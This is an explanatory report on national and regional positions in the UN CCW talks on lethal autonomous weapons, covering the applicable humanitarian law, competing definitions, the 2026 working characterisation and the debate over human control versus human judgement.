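# National and regional positions on human control over autonomous weapons, and their legal bases

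## The dispute, the law behind it and the places where states argue

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention in those tasks. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and nearly all of them now say that people must keep some control over them. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegation called human control important for keeping these weapons within the law, but said that each state should choose its own forms of control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria's delegation said that humans must always remain in control, and asked for negotiations on a protocol because many national interpretations would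 undermine the law. Both governments favour human control, but they disagree about what it consists of, whether existing law already settles the matter and whether states need a new treaty.

### What the weapons do

Two weapons that have been in service for decades illustrate the range. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and other navies mount on warships to shoot down incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, its radar searches for fast-approaching objects, its computer identifies which of them threaten the ship, and the gun fires. A missile skimming the sea leaves only seconds to respond, which is too little time for a sailor to approve each burst. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of radar to look for. The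 Harpy then flies there, detects an air-defence radar's emissions and dives into the radar without anyone approving the dive.

People often classify weapons by where the human stands in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human *on* the loop, it strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a Phalanx crew can. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, which is roughly the case with the Harpy. These categories describe only the last moments before a strike. The Harpy's crew decides beforehand where the weapon will fly and what it will look for, so that crew may have more control than a tired supervisor with four seconds to react.

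### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and binds every side, regardless of who started the war. Three of its rules matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers can expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they hope to gain directly from it. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

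The Harpy shows why autonomy strains these rules. Distinction is easy when the target is an air-defence radar, because its signal identifies it as military equipment. Proportionality is harder, because the signal does not show who lives near the antenna. Someone has to estimate that, and with this kind of weapon the last person to do so may have done it hours before the strike, for a whole area rather than for one known target.

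Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains all three rules. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye, among others, have not. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, notes that Article 36 of the protocol is also the source of the duty to carry out a legal review, a check on whether a state could use a new weapon lawfully.

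Customary law applies some of the same rules to states outside the Protocol. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. It then binds even states that never signed a treaty on the subject, except any that persistently objected while the rule was forming. Governments broadly accept distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as custom, and the US military's law-of-war manual includes all three. The United States also conducts legal reviews of its weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether custom requires any state to do so.

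Lawyers also separate the law as it is (*lex lata*) from the law as someone wants it to be (*lex ferenda*), and speeches in Geneva often blur the two. A speaker who says "Humans must retain control" may be describing a duty they think states already have, or proposing a new one. Additional Protocol I does not mention human control over weapons, so anyone who claims the duty already exists has to derive it from rules like the three above. The distinction matters in negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) traces the deadlock of November 2026 to the question of whether existing IHL adequately regulates these weapons.

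### The Convention, its consensus rule and the General Assembly

The main forum is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the register kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 128 parties. The Convention itself contains only general provisions. The rules on weapons are in five protocols, which UNODA lists as covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. In the 1995 laser protocol, states banned a weapon before anyone had used it, a precedent that supporters of a new treaty often cite.

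Each state chooses which protocols to join. According to the register, in March 2025 117 states were party to the protocol on incendiary weapons and 99 to the one on explosive remnants of war. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would bind only the states that joined it. Opponents still have a reason to block one, because a protocol with many parties can influence what courts and other governments come to accept as customary international law.

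They can stop it because the CCW works by consensus, meaning that a decision passes without a vote if no party objects. The CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) provide only that the conference decides "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention", without using the word consensus. According to the CCW record, a preparatory committee recommended a statement for the 2001 review conference that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. For review conferences, consensus therefore looks more like a settled practice than a written rule.

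Article 8 also allows a majority of parties to start negotiations. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes the procedure. A state proposes a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General asks all parties for their views. If 65 or more agree, a negotiating conference open to all states follows. That majority is only enough to convene the conference, and how the conference would adopt a text is a separate dispute.

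Human Rights Watch complained in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) that one country can block any proposal, and that a few countries did so on autonomous weapons at the review conference that December. A country can also use procedure to obstruct talks. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, described an annual meeting that stayed informal throughout because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only in return for limits on observers. According to the CCW's *Final report* (2025), three regional groups could not find anyone to chair the following year's meeting. Uganda's ambassador eventually agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last one day and skip the general debate. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, timed the meeting at 31 minutes.

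Defenders of consensus value the range of states it includes. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who had chaired the talks, presented the consensus as evidence that states with very different security outlooks can still find common ground in the CCW. He has a point, because a text to which no military power objected is good evidence of the minimum they will all tolerate, and a treaty among like-minded states could not provide that. Austria described a drawback of consensus at the same meeting, complaining that a few delegations had arrived at the last minute with demands that removed important paragraphs from a text three years in the making.

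Observers, including states outside the treaty, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups, may attend but cannot block anything. Under the 2006 draft rules, the ICRC may take part in deliberations, while non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings, submit papers and speak if the presiding officer invites them and the plenary approves. Some observers use this access to argue over single paragraphs. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) told states that they must not weaken or narrow the draft's description of the weapons.

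The other forum is the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions on subjects like this are recommendations. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted that December, the Assembly "encourages" further exchanges and "calls upon" CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". It "decides" only to put the item on its own agenda for the next year.

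A majority in the UN General Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It cannot make states join the treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that one. Assembly resolutions can also be evidence that a rule of customary international law is forming. The International Court of Justice accepted this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but found that resolutions adopted with many votes against and abstentions were not enough to show a customary ban on using those weapons.

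### From 2014 to November 2026

CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss what they call lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The chairs reported on these meetings on their own responsibility, according to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), so the reports committed no government. The same conference created the Group of Governmental Experts, and its decision, reproduced by the CCW (2017), called for ten days of meetings in 2017. The Group is open to delegations from all parties rather than limited to selected experts, and 73 parties sent delegations in 2022, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Its mandates, unlike the 2006 draft rules, expressly require it to work and to adopt its reports by consensus.

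The Group's first notable product was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019 and which the CCW's *Final report* (2019) gives in full. The first principle is that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. The second is that states must retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The third links human-machine interaction to compliance with the law, with its "quality and extent" depending on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. This third principle was the only addition to the previous year's list, according to Article 36 (2019), an advocacy group named after the Protocol's article on legal review.

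Four more principles cover accountability within a responsible chain of human command and control, legal reviews of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and acquisition by terrorists, and risk assessment during design and testing. The remaining four are that states should consider how the technology might help them uphold IHL, that they should not anthropomorphise it, that they should not hamper its peaceful uses, and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

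The word "control" occurs only once in the 11 principles, in the phrase about command. The principles protect human responsibility, which is compatible with very little control, since a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that nobody could have stopped. The duty to check new weapons applies only "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so states outside Additional Protocol I could accept it. The parties affirmed all 11 principles without prejudice to future discussions. The NGO Article 36 noted that France and Germany nevertheless presented them elsewhere as a political declaration.

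Progress then stalled. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in 2021 the Group could not agree even on how to record its discussions, and that the options before it ranged from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a new mandate, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker, which probably made it possible for the parties to agree on the mandate.

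Under that mandate, In den Bosch introduced a draft known as the rolling text in 2024 and revised it after successive rounds of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a paragraph was not agreed merely because it had stayed in the draft for two years. UNODA lists the last version under 5 June 2026. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the Group adopted a final report with agreed elements, including a requirement of human judgement and control. The review conference that ended on 21 November gave the Group two more years to develop an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

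### What counts as a state's position

Governments state their positions in several ways, and the differences matter when two sources for the same state seem to conflict. A national directive, such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, is an order to the state's own forces. That makes it the best evidence of what a government is willing to accept, but it need not reflect any view about what the law requires of other states, and the government can rewrite it.

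Working papers are the best source for legal reasoning, because governments usually approve them and they have room for argument. But a joint paper is a compromise among its sponsors, and an observer's paper does not represent any state's position. UNODA's page for the Group's 2026 sessions lists five numbered papers. Two came from states, Türkiye and Egypt (Egypt has signed the CCW but not ratified it), and the other three came from the Chair, the ICRC and a private association. An oral statement carries less weight than a paper but is often more recent.

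Votes are easy to compare across countries, but each vote covers a whole text, so a delegation may vote yes despite a strong objection to one paragraph. The explanation of vote, a short speech in which a delegation gives its reasons, therefore often matters more than the vote.

Joining a consensus is the weakest sign that a state agrees. On 4 September 2026, hours before the Group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegation said it would join. According to a United Nations machine transcript, it also said that the elements create no new obligations, that the paragraphs containing "must" bind each state only to the extent of its existing duties, and that accepting them did not mean recognising them as customary law. It also opposed using the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Counting Türkiye among the states that accept a legal duty of human control because it joined the consensus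 would therefore nearly reverse its position.

The transcript needs careful reading because it was produced by speech recognition and carries a notice that it is not an official record. It records Türkiye as rejecting "a legally binding instrument or laws", but the speaker almost certainly said "on LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems).

The number of supporters depends on which of these expressions are counted. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had at some time backed a legally binding instrument, but only a little over 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. JURIST reported that during the November conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Of the 70 or so states in August, 66 were CCW parties, one more than the coalition says the Article 8 route requires.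 However, those states had endorsed a basis for talks and had not yet had to tell the Secretary-General that they wanted a conference despite objections from Russia or the United States.

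## What counts as an autonomous weapon

For years the British government said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. British military doctrine defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon could do that, so the promise did not rule out any weapon that Britain owned or was likely to buy. The scope of other governments' demands for human control also depends on how they define autonomous weapons. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, describes how differing views of autonomy took up most of the Group of Governmental Experts' first meeting in November 2017.

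A hypothetical weapon makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and strike vehicles that carry air-defence radars. The crew does not know how many of these vehicles are in the area, or where they are. When the munition's sensors find a match in its library of radar signals and vehicle shapes, it dives and explodes without anyone's approval, probably killing whoever is in the vehicle. The crew can call it back by radio as long as the link holds. Its software does not learn during the flight. A vehicle can drive 80 kilometres in two hours, so a radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be parked beside a clinic when the munition finds it.

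### Definitions based on function

Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator (quoted in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Engaging a target means attacking it. The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is or whether a human is watching. The Directive's earlier version expressly included systems that an operator can override (quoted in Conn 2016, *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*). The radar hunter is therefore an autonomous weapon under the US definition, whether or not it has a radio link.

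The Directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar is semi-autonomous. Its seeker homes in on the radar's emissions, but as Sari points out, it refines the point of impact and does not choose between possible targets. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior officials' approval that autonomous weapons generally need before development and again before use.

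The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same test. Its definition covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. In 2015 it said that selecting included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and that attacking included damaging or destroying it, so a weapon can meet the definition without killing anyone. The definition also covers the radar-hunting weapon, but that does not mean the ICRC wants it banned. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars among "military objectives by nature", things that are military whatever their current use, and proposes limiting autonomous weapons to such targets.

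### Definitions based on independence

China set a much higher bar in a working paper of 2018, which listed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient payload and the means to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire execution of the task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
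- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* concludes that no existing weapon fits this definition and that none is likely to in the foreseeable future. The radar hunter is lethal, but its crew can recall it, its library restricts what it attacks, and it does not learn. The fourth feature is also somewhat circular, because a weapon that strikes regardless of its target is already unlawful.

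In 2022 China kept the five features but used them to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, the only ones it would ban. It also defined "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. The radar hunter seems acceptable while its radio works. If the enemy jams the link, people can no longer suspend the weapon, but it still lacks most of the unacceptable features. It then falls into neither class, as do many of the weapons that worry other governments.

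The older British definition also required independence, but in reasoning. The system had to be able to choose among several courses of action based on its understanding of intent and its perception of its surroundings. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called this clearly out of step with most other governments' definitions. That same year, according to Sari, Britain told the Group that systems like the Phalanx can detect targets within parameters set by a controller, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. The radar hunter would have fallen outside the definition for the same reason. Britain has since changed its test. In its 2022 policy on military AI, it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", so whether the radar hunter counts now depends on how the crew uses it.

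France distinguishes fully from partially autonomous weapons. Under the definitions it adopted in 2021, a fully autonomous weapon acts without any human supervision or link to a chain of command, and can set its own objectives or change its rules and mission without human approval. France has renounced such weapons. With a partially autonomous weapon, commanders assess the situation and then delegate tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within a framework they have set. The radar hunter fits this second description well, so France could use it, subject to restrictions.

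In written submissions to UN bodies, Russia has defined autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned devices, other than munitions, that are meant for combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for munitions excludes a weapon that hunts radars and destroys itself in the strike. A reusable drone that fired a missile at the same target could qualify, even though the effect on the target would be the same.

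A state's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't exempt it from the law that applies to every weapon. Britain, China, France and Russia are all parties to Additional Protocol I, so each must review the legality of a radar-hunting weapon and follow the rules on attack, however it classifies the weapon. The definition matters when a government attaches something further to it, for example a ban, a promise or an approval procedure. China can support a ban because the class it would ban is close to empty. The United States' definition covers weapons already in service, and the government attaches a procedure to it rather than a ban.

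### The characterisation of September 2026

Paragraph 25 of the 2026 consensus report contains the first description of these weapons this detailed that all of these governments have agreed to. The Group calls it a "working characterisation", not a definition. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Sari on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives the opening sentence, which describes such a system as at least one weapon combined with technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator stepping in. The United Nations transcript of 4 September records the understandings on which the Group had proceeded, which In den Bosch, as Chair, read out shortly before the report was adopted.

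Earlier drafts described the components as "functionally integrated". The United States and Britain disliked the phrase, while Mexico wanted to keep it to show that the parts need not be in one physical unit. In den Bosch replaced it with "operating together" and said that the meaning was the same. Sari disputes this in a post. A weather station may supply data to a missile battery that could fire without it. "Functionally integrated" would have excluded the station, but "operating together" might include it, along with any networked sensor or computer that can supply data for a strike. States could then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

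The combination has to include a weapon and carry out the attack, so software that only recommends targets to people does not qualify, however much those people rely on it. SIPRI drew the same conclusion from an earlier draft, citing Israel's reported use of such software in Gaza.

According to In den Bosch, the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, and neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. He added that the Group had considered proposals based on design or function and had not adopted them. China made one such proposal on 31 August, the first day of the final session. Its delegation asked to limit the class to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the machine transcript of that afternoon, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*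 (2026). The delegation worried about devices built to mark or illuminate targets, which might kill someone by accident.

In den Bosch answered with the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved very good at destroying tanks. His example is persuasive, because a design test depends on what a manufacturer says a weapon is for. The Chinese wording would also have excluded the radar hunter, whose designers could truthfully say that it exists to destroy radars. But a capability test has a drawback too. A Phalanx in automatic mode can do everything the sentence describes if an incoming aircraft has a pilot, and Czechia's delegation warned that afternoon against including air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire.

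*"Identifying, selecting, and engaging"* means that a weapon must be able to do all three. In 2019 the Group wrote "identification, selection or engagement", and the Chair's draft of May 2025 had only "select and engage". The return of "identify" alarmed some delegations because, as *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) explains, some people used the word for recognising an object that matches a target profile and others for drawing up the profile. Under the second meaning, nearly every real weapon would fall outside the definition, including the radar hunter, because people wrote its library. Subparagraph (a), discussed below, closes most of this loophole.

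South Africa wanted to use the phrase "positively identify" in the description of an autonomous weapon, hoping it would add certainty and reliability. The phrase might have had the opposite effect, because a weapon too crude to identify anything reliably could have fallen outside the description. The adopted sentence does not include "positively".

The phrase "without intervention by a human being operating the system", read together with "is capable of", includes a weapon that can complete an attack by itself even if a supervisor is watching. The radar hunter therefore still belongs to the class even though its crew can recall it. Whether the ability to recall it is enough control is a separate question, and In den Bosch told delegations that the paragraph was not about human control at all.

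### The dispute over "lethal"

For a decade, delegations argued about whether to keep the word "lethal", which is in the Group's name. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that wanted to keep it because it is part of the mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, Switzerland and others saw no need for it. They pointed out that IHL does not classify weapons by lethality, that lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects.

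The Chair's draft of May 2025 defined "lethal" as able to cause death to a person, but he dropped that definition in September. He kept subparagraph (b), which in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS provides that a system is not excluded from the category of LAWS just because it can be used "in a way that does not result in loss of life", for example to destroy objects or cause injury.

That left the word "lethal" in the name with almost no function. On 31 August, In den Bosch proposed adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence, because some delegations would not accept the paragraph otherwise. Panama's delegate objected that IHL does not define the term, and asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon caused a civilian to lose a limb but not their life. Russia had similar doubts about the term and suggested "lethal consequences". In den Bosch replied that nobody knows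 the consequences until after the weapon is used. Ukraine was impatient with the argument and noted that IHL leaves many basic notions undefined. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland suggested just "force", which the US delegation said it could consider.

The phrase adopted that Friday, "in a way that results in loss of life", looks like the test based on consequences that In den Bosch had rejected on Monday. But according to his recorded understanding, "is capable of" governs the phrase, so the weapon only has to be able to kill. On that reading, the word "lethal" excludes few weapons. A drone that jams radars would fall outside the definition, but nearly anything with a warhead would fall inside, including the radar hunter, even when it hits an empty vehicle. Without that reading, a government could argue that a weapon for destroying equipment is not lethal, which would justify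 the critics' worry about the word.

### Who chose the target?

Subparagraph (a) was the harder problem, and whether the radar hunter is in the class depends on it. Sari sets out the June 2026 draft, which had two sentences. Under the first, a system stays in the class even if a human has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This exclusion resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons and is meant to leave out ordinary guided missiles, which do not choose between targets.

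The scope of the definition then depended on what a group is. If "all radar vehicles in this valley" qualified as a group, hardly any weapon would count as autonomous. Bangladesh wanted the wording "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each target. In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets", arguing that Bangladesh's wording made the word "group" superfluous.

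His recorded understanding addresses the valley. It defines a specific group as one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Choosing a category or class and letting the system determine what to strike within it does not exclude the system from the characterisation. The radar hunter's crew chose a category, so paragraph 25 covers the radar hunter.

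If a reconnaissance aircraft instead photographs four radar vehicles belonging to one battery at noon, and the crew launches the same munition against that battery, the exclusion seems to apply, because the four vehicles are a formation that people have identified. But the software is the same, and the munition would dive just as readily on a fifth radar that arrived at one o'clock. One munition can thus be a lethal autonomous weapon system in the morning and an ordinary munition in the afternoon, because the opening sentence defines the class by what the weapon can do, while the exclusion depends on what its users knew and decided. That may be sensible, since the risk does depend on what the crew knows, but it will make the class hard to apply to a weapon before anyone has planned an attack with it, which is when legal reviews usually take place.

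Ireland's delegation, supporting a Brazilian proposal, argued that the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. In den Bosch offered to make the exclusion depend on people determining "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text, because a weapon that waits and then selects the moment of engagement itself would still count as an autonomous weapon. Singapore and India replied that nobody can fix the exact moment even for missiles and torpedoes in wide use today. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack". The understandings that In den Bosch read out on 4 September cover who must determine the targets but not how recently they must have done so, which is most of what matters when a battery is photographed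 at noon and struck at two.

### Why states agreed, and how they read the result

Delegations could accept paragraph 25 largely because it commits them to little. As France's delegation said on 31 August, describing a weapon does not prohibit or restrict it, and a weapon outside the description remains subject to IHL. Subparagraph (c) leaves future understandings open, and its December draft expressly allowed for excluding certain types of systems later. Governments worried about their air defences could therefore postpone the argument over excluding them, as Italy recommended. Each camp also gained something. Governments that insisted on lethality got "loss of life", those that opposed it got subparagraph (b), and those with guided missiles to protect got the exclusion in (a).

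The agreement was still a shift in position for some governments. France's delegation read the draft as covering weapons that identify, select and fire once activated, even if people have set some of the target's characteristics in advance. It read the draft as excluding weapons that are autonomous in only part of that sequence, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning. The class France accepted in 2026 therefore includes most of the weapons it had called partially autonomous in 2021. China and Russia moved further from their written definitions, since paragraph 25 does not require that a weapon evolve on its own or be impossible to terminate, and it makes no general exception for munitions. Their agreement does not mean that either country has given up its own definition for deciding what a treaty should ban.

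The Chair's understandings would settle several of the remaining doubts if states accept them. He invited comments after reading them out, and the transcript shows no delegation contesting them. This is useful evidence of what the Group meant, and it makes it harder to claim later that the Group had adopted a design test. However, silence on the last evening of a three-year negotiation does not amount to agreement, and a chair's statement is not part of the text.

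Only Türkiye spoke at that point. It said that it would not discuss paragraph 25, then recorded its view that the characterisation is merely descriptive. Four days earlier it had called the exclusion "dear to our heart". It had opposed the timing condition because loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles might lose an exemption that they could otherwise claim through target designation alone. Britain, too, had wanted wording that did not cover munitions already in use, including loitering munitions. On the Chair's reading, a loitering munition sent after a category of vehicles is in the class however long it has been in service. A government that wants to keep its own version out could describe the category as a group that its officers have determined.

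## Control, judgement and involvement: what the competing terms require

The crew of the radar-hunting munition set the limits of its search and can recall it by radio, but they do not choose which radar it hits or when. Governments disagree about whether that is enough, and the terms they use for the human role lead to different answers. Some terms apply to the weapon, some to the decision to use force, and some only to the effects on the ground. The terms also differ in whether they require people to act during design, at launch or at the moment of the strike, and in whether they require that someone be able to intervene once the weapon is in the air.

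### Meaningful human control

The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a briefing on British policy, and applied it to individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out nominal control. An operator who approves whatever target a computer proposes, without the time or information to question it, is formally in the loop but has very little control. In comments on an early draft of the rolling text, Article 36 (2024) quoted the ICRC's observation that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or exactly when and where force will be applied. This is true of the crew using a radar-hunting weapon.

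Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC adopted the term "meaningful human control", as did governments such as Belgium and Peru. It is still in use. On 18 November, during the review conference, the ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control.

According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, Stop Killer Robots, which supports the concept, told the Group that it requires people to remain responsible, limit what the weapon can do in practice and understand it well enough, but does not require constant direct control. The ICRC adds testing and predictability, which it calls essential for meaningful control, because nobody can control a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted a human to assess compliance with the law within a responsible chain of command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement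 on Box V* (2026) also argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful control.

Article 36 (2025) referred to control and judgement over both the use and the effects of these weapons. The ICRC emphasises effects. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the Group on the afternoon of 1 September that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control what it does in the circumstances of a specific attack.

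The supporters are less united about timing. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, described an online consultation in May 2025 at which Human Rights Watch said that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. It pointed out that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it. The ICRC said at the same consultation that a combination of prohibitions and restrictions could establish the necessary control. Under that approach, a limit that the crew set before launch would count as control, provided it kept the weapon's effects within bounds.

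### The American and British alternatives

Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has required weapon designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". This judgement concerns the decision to use force, so an operator need not control the weapon manually. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, if all they do is press a button whenever the machine recommends a strike. But a commander may also judge a launch with great care and then have no way to respond to what happens next.

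The United States has several objections to "human control". Varella reports that at the May 2025 consultation, the US delegation said that governments interpret the term differently and that treating judgement and control as a single standard would only leave more room for interpretation. In September 2026 it told the Group that neither concept has any status in customary law and that the Group had never agreed on the words "human control". It also appealed to the ordinary meaning of "control", saying that weapons have contained automated controls for decades and that these carry out human judgements about what the law requires. For example, a person may set a timer to disarm a munition after two hours, and nobody has to operate the timer during the flight.

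In March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations rejected this as too weak. Pakistan explained in September, according to the United Nations transcript, that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. A commander could take great care and still launch a weapon that no one can limit. This distinction seems right, and the American wording leaves out capacity.

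Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can be real-time supervision or parameters set beforehand. "Involvement" is a weak word by itself, since a person can be involved in an attack without deciding anything. British diplomats were more specific in May 2025, when they defined judgement as the ability to decide which action to take, and control as the means of ensuring human intervention over the weapon's life cycle and of managing its effects. By September 2026 they were describing *human* control as only one part of a broader set of controls, and human judgement as the part that states must keep, a position close to the American view.

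"Human element" and "human-machine interaction" name the subject but set no standard. The Group's 2017 report called for more study of human-machine interaction, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* says the next year's report summarised discussions of the human element in the use of lethal force. Eleven European states still used "human element" in the title of a working paper in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Such phrases let delegations discuss the matter before they agreed on anything. But pressing a launch button is also human-machine interaction, so a government can endorse the phrase without accepting any particular degree of control.

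### From "judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The rolling text needed wording that both camps could accept. The July 2024 draft combined the British term "involvement" with the American term "judgement", as "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". By May 2025, "control" had replaced "involvement", making the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sweden and Belgium later reminded the Group that they already considered this a compromise because it omitted "meaningful".

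Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure human judgement and control across the life cycle of the weapons to keep their "use and effects" within international law. States should also ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a self-deactivation timer would be enough, even if no human could intervene.

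At the May 2025 consultation, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the ICRC supported the term, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. According to Varella's account, the delegations that wanted to distinguish judgement from control did so in incompatible ways. South Africa said that control means direct engagement with the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process, and that judgement is the higher-level decision about when, how and under what conditions to use it. Australia placed control measures in design, testing and the setting of parameters, and assigned judgement to commanders. Under South Africa's definition, the radar hunter's crew have little control once it is searching, whereas under Australia's, they and the engineers may have exercised all the control they need before it takes off.

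The draft's main sentence then lost "context-appropriate" and called for "human judgement and control", while a separate paragraph listed the factors that determine what is needed. On 1 September 2026 In den Bosch proposed changing this to "control and human judgement". He explained that some delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. In return he offered a new sentence stating that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with IHL. That lunchtime, according to UNODA (2026), a peace group and a German foundation held a side event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

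Delegations on both sides thought the change of order mattered. Israel said that "human judgement and control", read as one concept, strongly suggests continuing human control over the weapon's operation. Pakistan objected that if only judgement is expressly human, readers may conclude that a system can control itself. Finland came close to that reading on the same afternoon. Its delegation said that every weapon has a point after which people cannot abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could still abort it. Egypt and Sri Lanka wanted judgement first because a person has to decide what the law requires before any control can enforce it.

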